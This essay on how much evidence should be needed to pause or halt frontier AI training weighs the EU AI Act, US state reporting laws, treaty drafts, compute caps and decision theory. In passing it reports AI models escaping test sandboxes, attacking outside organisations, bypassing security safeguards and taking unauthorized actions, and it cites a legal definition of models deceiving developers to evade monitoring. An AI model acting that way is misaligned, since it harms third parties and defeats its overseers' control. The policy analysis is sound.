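A halt is more like grounding an aircraft after engineers discover a fault than like a criminal conviction, although both a halt and a conviction follow a full hearing and have severe consequences. A conviction is a finding that someone committed a crime, and it carries blame and punishment, whereas a halt can be imposed on a blameless developer and ends when the developer meets the stated conditions.

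"Beyond reasonable doubt" suits some of the questions that a halt would raise. Whether a company secretly used 28,000 extra chips is a question about the past, and records can settle it. The standard works badly for forecasts, because nobody could exclude every reasonable doubt about whether an unfinished model would cause a disaster. Even if a panel were sure that the chance of disaster was one in fifty, it would need a rule, separate from the standard of proof, about how large a chance is too large.

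If the staged scheme copied the Court's highest threshold directly, it would be nearly impossible to halt a run for being dangerous. A better version would probably keep that threshold for punishing deliberate breaches and use a lower one for dangerous runs, after an equally full hearing.

### The steps in the EU's AI Act

The European Union already has a staged scheme in force for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, although it mainly concerns models that companies release. Its strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, which could cause harm on a large scale. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, which since 2 August 2026 has had the power to demand information, evaluate a model and request measures. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these as "graduated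 powers" that should escalate in that order.

The required proof does not rise steadily as the measures get heavier. The table's first six rows come from the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*. The last row comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which adds procedural rules.

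| Step | Who acts | What the text requires | Does it state a threshold of suspicion or proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | Scientific panel | "reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | Yes, a low one |
| Request for documents and information (Article 91) | Commission | Any information beyond the standard documents must be "necessary" for assessing compliance | No |
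| Evaluation to check compliance (Article 92) | AI Office | The information already gathered is "insufficient" | No |
| Evaluation of systemic risk (Article 92) | AI Office | No set finding, though the text points to alerts as a typical reason | No |
| Mitigation measures (Article 93) | Commission | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk | Yes |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Commission | The request is "necessary and appropriate" | No |
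| Urgent interim measures (Implementing Regulation, Article 5) | Commission | A "prima facie finding" of an infringement, and an urgent risk of serious damage | Yes |

The alert is the step most like the Court's lowest threshold. More than half the members of the scientific panel must vote for an alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to the panel, so a full panel needs 31 votes. The experts must also describe the facts and give their reasons. Alerts are meant to lead to follow-ups such as investigations, according to the European Commission's *Recital 163*, an explanatory passage in the Act. But the Commission does not have to act on an alert, and it can ask for documents without one.

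The lack of a threshold for document requests is easy to defend. The Court needs a threshold because an investigation singles out a country and may be politically motivated. A regulator can avoid singling out a company by putting the same questions to the whole industry. Christoph suggests sending requests to everyone who has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. An AI agreement could do the same and drop its lowest threshold, at least for routine questions.

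Evaluations are much more intrusive. Under the Implementing Regulation, the Commission can demand the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), access to the computers that host it, and every kind of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. The Commission can do all this merely because it lacks information or wants to investigate systemic risk. That may be acceptable when a company deals with one regulator under one legal system. An international body would send inspectors from rival states, so governments would have good reason to require actual suspicion before an evaluation.

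Oddly, Article 93 requires the Commission to have "serious and substantiated concern", based on an evaluation, before it requests mitigation measures, but sets no such condition for taking a model off the market. The requirement that measures be "necessary and appropriate" concerns proportionality and leaves open how sure the Commission must be of the facts. The drafters may have assumed that a recall would come only after an evaluation, and a court would certainly want to see evidence, but the Article does not require an evaluation first. The Rome Statute states its highest threshold for its heaviest measure, and an AI agreement should do the same.

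Companies do have some protection. The AI Office can begin a "structured dialogue" before it requests measures, and if a company offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Article 94 of the Act also applies an older EU product-safety rule, which normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. The most detailed rights apply to fines, which can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the case file. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages.

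#### Interim measures without an end date

The interim measures come closest to the pause in the illustration. The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, on an initial finding that the company appears to have broken the law. As with an arrest, it acts before the proof is complete and must show urgency as well as suspicion. But the measure requires an apparent infringement, not just danger, so a company that had followed every rule could object.

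The Implementing Regulation sets no end date for such a measure. In EU competition law, Regulation 1/2003 also allows interim measures on a prima facie finding, but only for a specified period, which the Commission can renew. The product-safety rule partly makes up for the missing end date, since an authority that acts without first hearing the company must hear it as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision, but a duty to review promptly is a weaker limit than a fixed date.

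None of these provisions mentions stopping a training run. Recall and interim measures both concern a model's release, which normally comes after the run is over.

### The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has started to use these powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. The AI Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Technological Sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

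By 6 December the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or possibly January. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had already described the EU as investigating both companies. Companies may therefore suffer some of the reputational damage even at the inquiry stage, whatever the law calls it.

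The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and request measures without opening formal proceedings, so opening them would matter less than opening an investigation does at the ICC. Formal proceedings are a step toward a fine, and the Implementing Regulation sets no threshold for starting them.

Stronger proof might not help much in these two cases, because the companies disclosed the breaches themselves. The main dispute is whether the Act applies, since it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers have contested the Act's reach since October, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. An international agreement would have the same problem if its drafters set careful thresholds but left testing outside its scope.

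### What a developer must know before it has to report

Two American state laws require developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to a state office. Both tie this duty to what the developer knows, but the reporting period begins at a different point under each law.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred. The 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the final wording quoted in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

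If engineers see logs on 1 March that give them good reason to believe a reportable incident has happened, and confirm it on 10 March, New York's deadline is 4 March. California's is 25 March if "discovering" an incident means confirming it. But the law does not define the word, and a regulator could argue that the engineers discovered the incident on 1 March, making the deadline 16 March. New York's version is better drafted, because a company cannot delay its report by declining to reach a conclusion.

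"Reasonable belief" sounds much like the Court's "reasonable grounds to believe", and the similarity suggests that an agreement could use such a phrase for the duty to report. But a low standard of belief helps little if the developer must believe that a disaster has already happened. SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, define four kinds of incident in the same terms:

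- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and the result is death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

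Only the last heading, deception, requires no harm. The two laws share a definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. It means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If an agent broke into another company's computers, hurt nobody and did a few million dollars of damage, the incident would therefore be covered only under the deception heading, and it might not qualify.

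Both laws also have a faster rule for emergencies. A developer that "discovers" an imminent risk of death or serious injury from an incident has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The New York bill uses "discovers" here rather than "reasonable belief", so the most urgent duty may require the most certainty, which an AI agreement should avoid.

The routine duties may be more useful for early warning because they don't require anyone to suspect a problem first. In both states, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months.

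### Proposals that tie a finding to a pause

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose linking test results directly to pauses, though they don't set out degrees of proof. Evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and development and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. Everyone would analyse the capability and add safeguards, and work would resume once the models met set safety thresholds. Companies could adopt the scheme voluntarily or by contract, or a government could make it law.

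The scheme is quick because a failed test leads straight to a pause. It also stops companies whose own models have not failed a test. The Court could never do this, since it has to find grounds against each suspect separately. This may be justified in AI because competitors often train similar models in similar ways, but an overseeing body should then have to show that the other training runs are similar.

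Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would give states a duty to act on the findings of safety tests. A threshold of computing power would determine which models need close oversight. Government AI safety institutes would test those models during development, at intervals they approve. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the countries in the treaty should ensure that its development pauses.

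The treaty provides for only one response, a pause, if the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk. It doesn't specify how convincing the evidence must be or when anyone must review the pause. The burden of proof is also somewhat unclear. One sentence says the institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But the next requires a pause if the institutes "determine" that it does, which puts the burden on them. The institutes will often be unable to reach either conclusion.

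Researchers disagree about this burden. According to the review, Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to prove danger, and he wants tests that would clearly persuade them, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as other high-risk industries do, though they accept that nobody can yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. The UK's institute has warned that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty might therefore pause every frontier model if developers had to prove safety by evaluations alone, but hardly any if institutes had to prove danger.

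Thresholds that rise in stages would let the institutes take intermediate measures. If they had reasonable grounds to believe that a model was dangerous, they could order a short pause and specify the tests that would settle the question. The developer would have to give them access, and the institutes would have to find stronger evidence before the pause expired.

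## The case for halting AI training on weaker evidence or at fixed limits

A staged scheme works only if stronger evidence turns up while there is still time to use it. Some people who want to restrict AI training doubt it will. They would let an oversight body stop a training run on slight evidence, require the developer to show that the run is safe, or ban every run above a certain size, even if no one can show that it is dangerous.

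### Proof of something that has not happened yet

The Court mostly deals with alleged past crimes. Delay is hard on victims and suspects, but the graves, orders and witnesses already exist, and investigators can look for them. An AI oversight body would often have to predict what a half-trained model will be able to do after another month of training, and it could not examine the later model because that model would not exist yet.

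Evaluators can test whether the current version of a model can break into a computer network. But the most convincing test of whether a model could help a novice start an epidemic would be to let a novice try, and nobody can responsibly run that test to the end. Evaluators have to use safer substitutes, which a developer can always call unrealistic. A rule that requires near-certainty before halting training may therefore delay the halt until the harm has occurred.

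*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* takes this view. It appeared online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. The drafters considered advising governments to take smaller steps first and keep a halt in reserve, but decided against it, partly because they are "not confident the situation will get much clearer before it's too late". If they are right, a panel could spend years at the inquiry stage and never gather enough evidence to call for a halt.

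In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates the point with someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog, somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop precisely because he does not know where the edge is.

Häggström's argument still needs evidence that frontier training in general is approaching something lethal, but not evidence against any particular run. The driver stops because he knows the canyon is close, and a driver who stopped for fog alone would never get anywhere. Similarly, a parliament needs good evidence that a pesticide is dangerous before banning it, but officials don't then have to prove the danger again for each farm.

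Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that point has come. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing.

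Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. He also argues that the probability of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, rather than being fixed. If so, the evidence about each developer matters, and a blanket halt would treat careful and reckless companies alike.

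But Amodei does not want to wait for proof either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies must slow down so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. The disagreement is about how much to do before the proof arrives, and every answer has drawbacks. For example, a halt that requires less evidence will stop more harmless runs.

### Making the developer show that a run is safe

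Tests of a model often end inconclusively. When they do, the training run continues if inspectors bear the burden of proof and stops if the developer bears it. An agreement's choice of who bears the burden could therefore decide more cases than its standard of proof.

Miotti and Wasil make the usual argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, which is that other dangerous industries already bear it. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it. The developer also knows the most about its model, creates the risk and collects the profit. An inspector who has to prove danger depends on records and access that the developer controls, and the developer gains if the answer stays unclear.

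#### When a company cannot rule a danger out

Anthropic applied a milder version of this rule to itself in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Under its safety policy, a model needed stronger protection once it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it added the protections because it could no longer rule out the possibility, as it had for earlier models. These measures made the model's weights harder to steal and blocked more requests for help with such weapons.

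OpenAI did much the same that July with ChatGPT Agent. It had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it applied the safeguards meant for systems that could.

Both companies still released their products, so these cases are a weak precedent for a halt, but they are a good one for acting on doubt when the response imposes a fairly small burden. An unnecessary filter costs some money and inconveniences some biologists. If the same doubt had required a halt, Anthropic would have had to hold back Opus 4 until someone settled the question, which might have taken a very long time.

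By late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted conditions of this kind to apply more widely. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei called for legislation that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds without "corresponding improvements in safety and security". The same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Under either proposal, a developer without adequate safeguards would have to wait, even if nobody had shown that its next model was dangerous.

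#### What would count as showing safety

The investor David Sacks has mocked Amodei's approach to regulation as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replies in Fortune that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but those industries mostly know what counts as passing, whereas AI developers have no test as good as loading an aircraft wing until it breaks.

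Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a test of a system's resistance to misuse, in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make it give harmful answers to ten questions. They often succeeded on individual questions, but none succeeded on all ten. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found methods that worked on all ten. A regulator who had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have had to withdraw the approval within a week.

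A full reversal of the burden could therefore become a permanent ban, even if its drafters did not intend one. It would also favour the largest companies, which can afford the most testing. A workable version would require developers to show specific results, such as that an outside team had tried and failed to steal the weights, or that the model still refused certain requests under a set amount of adversarial testing. These tests could not prove that a model was safe, but a failure would be a good reason to halt training.

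### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that its next generation of models needed better security and better alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) than it had at the time. The delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", nor to a credible concern that one had occurred, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

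Earlier delays that year had followed incidents. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic had also stopped some training earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

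A lawyer from the Court would find those delays familiar, because they followed events that investigators could establish. The November delay needed no such finding. Anthropic compared its precautions with the standard it thought the next model required, found them inadequate and waited. This is an example of a developer accepting the burden of proof despite the competitive disadvantage of waiting, since Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

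It is also a voluntary decision by one company, which chose both the standard and the delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had called the earlier slowdowns a good first step, but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that the White House accord six American companies signed on 29 September is voluntary too. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier.

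Short waits may also do little to delay superintelligence. On the same day, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put that wait into the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, the 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

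These estimates are a strong objection to using short delays to gain years for safety research. They matter less if the company needs six weeks to fix a specific problem, such as weak protection for its model weights.

### A limit that inspectors can count

An agreement could avoid arguments about whether a model is dangerous by capping the computing used in a training run. Developers measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, call computing a "pragmatic, albeit indirect, proxy" for risk. They prefer it as the main trigger over tests of dangerous capabilities, because evaluators can test only for dangers they have thought of. A cap can also take effect before a model has any dangerous capability.

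A cap on training mainly changes what inspectors have to prove, although people often describe it as acting on weaker evidence. A police officer who stops a speeding driver has to show that the car was doing 140 km/h, not that it was about to hit anyone. Similarly, inspectors would have to prove only that a training run had exceeded the limit. With good enough records, they could sometimes prove this beyond reasonable doubt, so an agreement could keep the Court's highest standard of proof and still stop a run that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

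*Article IV* of the treaty draft shows how this could work:

- Up to 10²² operations, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the country must report the run beforehand, with its training code, to a new International Superintelligence Agency. If the agency does not answer within 30 days, the run may go ahead, but the agency can extend its review as often as it likes.
- Above 10²⁴, the draft bans the run.
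- Post-training, which means further training of a model after its first phase, has a lower cap of 10²³. This also covers any training of models that existed before the treaty.

The draft counts chips in units of the Nvidia H100, which can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. Suppose a developer gets 40 per cent of that speed, a fairly ordinary figure for large training runs:

1,000 chips × 990 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

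At that rate, a run reaches 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. A cluster of 16 chips, roughly the largest that a country could leave unmonitored, would need about five years, so the monitoring rule works well with the cap. But the same 16 chips would pass the reporting threshold of 10²² in about 18 days, and the agency would have to rely on honest reporting for runs that small.

#### When algorithms improve

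A cap's main weakness is that developers keep learning to do more with the same computing. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that this would soon make any fixed limit outdated, and Finke notes that a cap alone would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving. Suppose a given capability each year needs a third as much computing as the year before. After five years, a training run at the cap would achieve what takes 243 times as much computing today, so the same cap would permit far more dangerous models.

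A cap is also a crude test, even on the day it takes effect. A large model for designing medicines might exceed it, while a smaller model trained on data about pathogens would not. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but they need a two-thirds vote of the agency's 15-member Executive Council.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts lower the cap as algorithms improve. If a new model matched the best earlier ones on a broad set of tests with half the computing, the panel would have grounds to tighten the limit. The treaty draft also lets the agency's Director-General change the limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, although the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Another article of the draft bans or controls research into more efficient training. These measures are sensible, but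 they bring back much of the judgement that a fixed number was supposed to avoid, because experts have to decide which tests count and which research is dangerous. A cap is still easier to apply than a finding of danger, because the experts argue about the limit occasionally rather than about every training run.

### What the treaty draft requires as evidence

The cap is only one of the draft's triggers, and most of the others are much vaguer.

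| Response | What someone must find | Who decides | Limits on the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a declared run | "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" | The agency | Lasts until the agency thinks it safe to continue |
| Switch off chips | Available methods cannot give enough assurance that the chips are not in prohibited use | The agency | None stated |
| Inspect a suspected site | "credible information about dangerous AI activities" | A majority of the Executive Council | At most 20 inspections per country a year |
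| Take away hardware or call for sanctions | A treaty violation | A majority of the Executive Council | None stated |
| Take protective action, including military attack | "credible evidence" of activities aimed at superintelligence that breach the treaty | Any member country | Must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort; the Council reviews it afterwards |

The power to pause a run requires very little proof and has no end date. Article IV does not require a hearing either, so one odd test result could hold up a developer indefinitely. The rule on switching off chips reverses the burden of proof completely, because the operator loses if the agency's methods are not good enough. This keeps developers from gaining by making their computers hard to check, but it also punishes an honest operator for a gap in the agency's technology.

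The draft also presumes intent. Article II requires everyone to assume that a developer who exceeds the training limits without the agency's authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. At the Court, prosecutors fought for well over a year to have genocidal intent included in the warrant for Al Bashir. Under the draft, inspectors would need to prove only the size of the run. The presumption would apply even to a company that carelessly trained an oversized weather model.

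#### Inspections need a vote and attacks do not

One country's satellites might spot a hot, windowless building in another country, drawing enough power for several thousand chips. The draft's dispute rules allow the first country to notify the other government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain. That government might answer that the building houses a bitcoin mine.

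The first country does not believe this and asks for an inspection. Under *Article X*, at least eight of the 15 Council members must agree, and inspectors must then get access within 24 hours. If only seven agree, nobody inspects the building. But the first country may still decide for itself that its evidence is credible and that nothing short of sabotage or an air strike will work. Outside emergencies, it must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish a statement explaining the action and the conditions for ending it.

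A country therefore needs nobody else's agreement to use the most destructive response in the draft. The draft uses the word "credible" in its tests for both inspection and attack, and does not specify how much more evidence an attack requires. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has proposed a closely related agreement. MIRI describes the agreement's protective actions as escalating from sanctions to cyber operations and then to seizing or disabling hardware. The same test applies at each stage, which is whether someone is "credibly moving towards" superintelligence.

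The drafters would reply that a country facing extinction cannot wait for a committee, and they cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to cases in which "an armed attack occurs", and governments disagree about how far it covers attacks that have not yet begun. Credible evidence can also be wrong. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist. If the Council later found that an attack had been unnecessary, it could reprimand the attacker or call for sanctions, but neither would restore the data centre or bring back anyone killed inside it.

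Governments would also have reasons to accuse their rivals. Finke recounts that the United States has accused Russia and North Korea of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and that Russia has accused the United States of breaking it through laboratories in Ukraine. If each country could decide for itself whether it had "credible evidence", both accusers could have claimed a right to act. Such accusations would do less damage if a shared body had to approve any use of force, or if the only immediate result were an inspection.

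### Who decides when a limit ends

A cap on computing has no natural end, unlike a criminal trial, which ends with a verdict. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set particular conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover what happens if a country wants to leave.

Finke recommends that a computing cap joined by NATO members and China last five years. During that time, the countries would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, catastrophic effects on society and AI systems that escape control. All members would have to accept the conditions, although Finke would consider letting a smaller group decide if full agreement seemed too unlikely. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the cap by two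 years or end it.

Governments would therefore have to be satisfied, with the experts advising them. This protects countries from an organisation that is too strict or too lax, but with NATO's 32 members and China, any one of 33 governments could reject the conditions. After a deadlock, a five-year cap would presumably lapse, so supporters who want to extend it have to persuade the others that the danger remains. The treaty draft has unlimited duration, so under it the governments that want to resume training have to persuade the rest.

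The withdrawal rules differ just as sharply. Finke would let a country withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, because the fastest frontier data centre took about that long to build. The remaining members would then have time to respond if an outsider started catching up. The treaty draft requires 12 months' notice, and a country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. Few governments would sign a treaty with that chip requirement, but Finke's rule would not restrain anyone for long, because a country could leave in four months with all its chips.

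People would try to manipulate any conditions for lifting the cap. Companies that wanted to resume training would try to meet the wording of a condition while ignoring its purpose. If the condition were a long period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause one. And a period without accidents under the cap would be weak evidence about what would happen without it.

### A short pause on limited proof

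A temporary pause with a firm end date would answer some of these objections, because a false alarm would delay the developer by only weeks. The treaty draft already lets the agency pause a run on worrying signs, and it separately makes the Director-General's emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. Applying that 30-day limit to pauses would be an easy improvement.

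Häggström and Lifland would still object that a month is far too short to learn how to control superintelligence. They are right, and an agreement that accepted their view of the danger would need a general halt or a very low cap. A short pause only allows time to answer a narrower question, such as whether one model can help with pathogens as much as a first test suggested.

Rivals could also abuse short pauses by making one accusation after another. Twelve 30-day pauses would stop a training run for almost a year. The drafters could require new evidence for each pause and limit the total, much as the treaty draft limits inspections.

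They would also need a rule for a pause that ends without a clear answer. Letting the run continue unchanged would reward a developer whose model is hard to test, while extending the pause indefinitely would amount to a halt on limited proof. A compromise is to let the run resume under stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did with its release in 2025, and to stop it again if the developer fails to implement them. Inspectors can check for these safeguards even if nobody yet knows how dangerous the model is.

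## How the costs of error should set each threshold

People who would stop a training run on slight evidence usually think that missing a real danger would be far worse than raising a false alarm. Those who want firmer proof tend to think the two errors are closer in severity, or that a halt would prevent less harm than its supporters expect. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, offers a way to calculate a threshold from these opinions.

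### The basic rule

Suppose an overseeing body thinks a run is dangerous with probability p. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning action against a safe run. Let M be the cost of a missed danger, meaning that the body leaves a dangerous run alone. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × M. The body should act when doing nothing costs more:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

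p × M + p × F > F

p > F / (F + M)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. Only the ratio of F to M matters, so they can be measured in dollars, lives or any other unit, as long as it is the same for both.

John Kaplan, an American law professor, applied this rule to criminal trials in his 1968 article *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* summarizes his version as convicting when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di). Di measures how bad a wrongful conviction is, and Dg measures how bad a wrongful acquittal is. Kaplan's formula is the same as the one above, with Di in place of F and Dg in place of M.

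The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, F is 10, M is 1 and the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91.

*Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) explains that the number of mistakes depends on how many defendants are innocent, how good the evidence is and how well the court judges it, as well as on the threshold. Courts using the threshold would therefore not necessarily wrongly acquit ten people for each one they wrongly convicted.

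#### Counting the right decisions too

Kaplan's critics object that he counted only the mistakes, and that a court should also count the good done by convicting a guilty person. Jellema describes an example by Lillquist, who gives a correct conviction a value of 1, a correct acquittal 0, a wrongful acquittal −1 and a wrongful conviction −10. With these values, the threshold falls to 83 per cent.

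The simple formula gives this answer if F and M measure how much worse each mistake is than the right decision. For an innocent defendant, the difference is 0 − (−10) = 10. For a guilty one, it is 1 − (−1) = 2, so the threshold is 10/(10 + 2), or 83 per cent. But Blackstone's ratio then no longer fixes the threshold. Laudan and Saunders collected proposals that all accepted the ten-to-one ratio, and the resulting thresholds ranged from 55 to 95 per cent.

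Günther (2026) defends Kaplan in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*. He argues that convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent are both perfectly just, so a judge should value them equally and can leave them out of the calculation. He also ties the cost of a wrongful conviction to the length of the sentence. In his illustration, which he offers as a proof of concept, the threshold is 91 per cent for a murder that carries 30 years in prison but only 57 per cent for shoplifting, which carries up to four years and a fine. This method departs far from existing law, including that of the ICC, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for every crime it tries.

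#### Danger that lies ahead

Jellema applies the rule to an imagined law that lets courts detain repeat violent offenders who may attack someone again. This case is closer to AI training because the court has to predict what will happen. Jellema first assumed that missing a dangerous person was ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one. That assumption gave a threshold of about 10 per cent, which seemed far too low.

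The ten-to-one ratio came from comparing three days in hospital with a killing, but Jellema's imagined law allowed up to two years' detention and also covered assaults much less serious than murder. Costs that fitted the law better raised the threshold to about 50 per cent.

Someone who already wants a particular threshold could abuse this method by adjusting the costs until he gets it. But he would have to give a reason for each adjustment, and others could dispute that reason.

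### An invented example

The costs below are invented, and F and M again measure how much worse each mistake is than the right decision.

| Response | F | M | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 1 | 20 | 1/21, about 5% |
| Pause | 50 | 200 | 50/250 = 20% |
| Halt | 500 | 500 | 500/1,000 = 50% |

The thresholds rise, as they do at the Court, because the harm from a false alarm grows faster from stage to stage than the harm from a missed danger. That pattern isn't guaranteed. If a dangerous run could kill a great many people, M for the halt might be 50,000 instead of 500, and the halt threshold would be 500/50,500, or about 1 per cent, which is lower than the threshold for an inquiry. At a 3 per cent chance of danger, the overseeing body would shut down the run but would not be allowed to ask the developer about it.

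### What a missed inquiry costs

The absurd result comes from treating each response as independent of the others. An overseeing body that never inquires will seldom find the evidence it needs for a pause or a halt, so failing to inquire also loses most of the benefit those later steps could have had.

In *Multistage Adjudication*, Kaplow (2013) works out how the costs of error should set each threshold in legal systems with any number of stages. Most of the article concerns lawsuits over past conduct, but it also covers decisions about what to allow in future, such as whether to approve a drug or a merger. In those cases, officials should continue to the next stage if the harm they expect to prevent there exceeds the combined cost of continuing and of mistakenly forbidding harmless things.

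To correct the example, assume that eight in ten dangerous runs move from an inquiry to a pause, and eight in ten of those move from a pause to a halt. For safe runs, the figure is one in ten at each step. The calculation works backwards from the halt:

- **Halt:** F is 500 and M is 50,000, so the threshold is still about 1 per cent.
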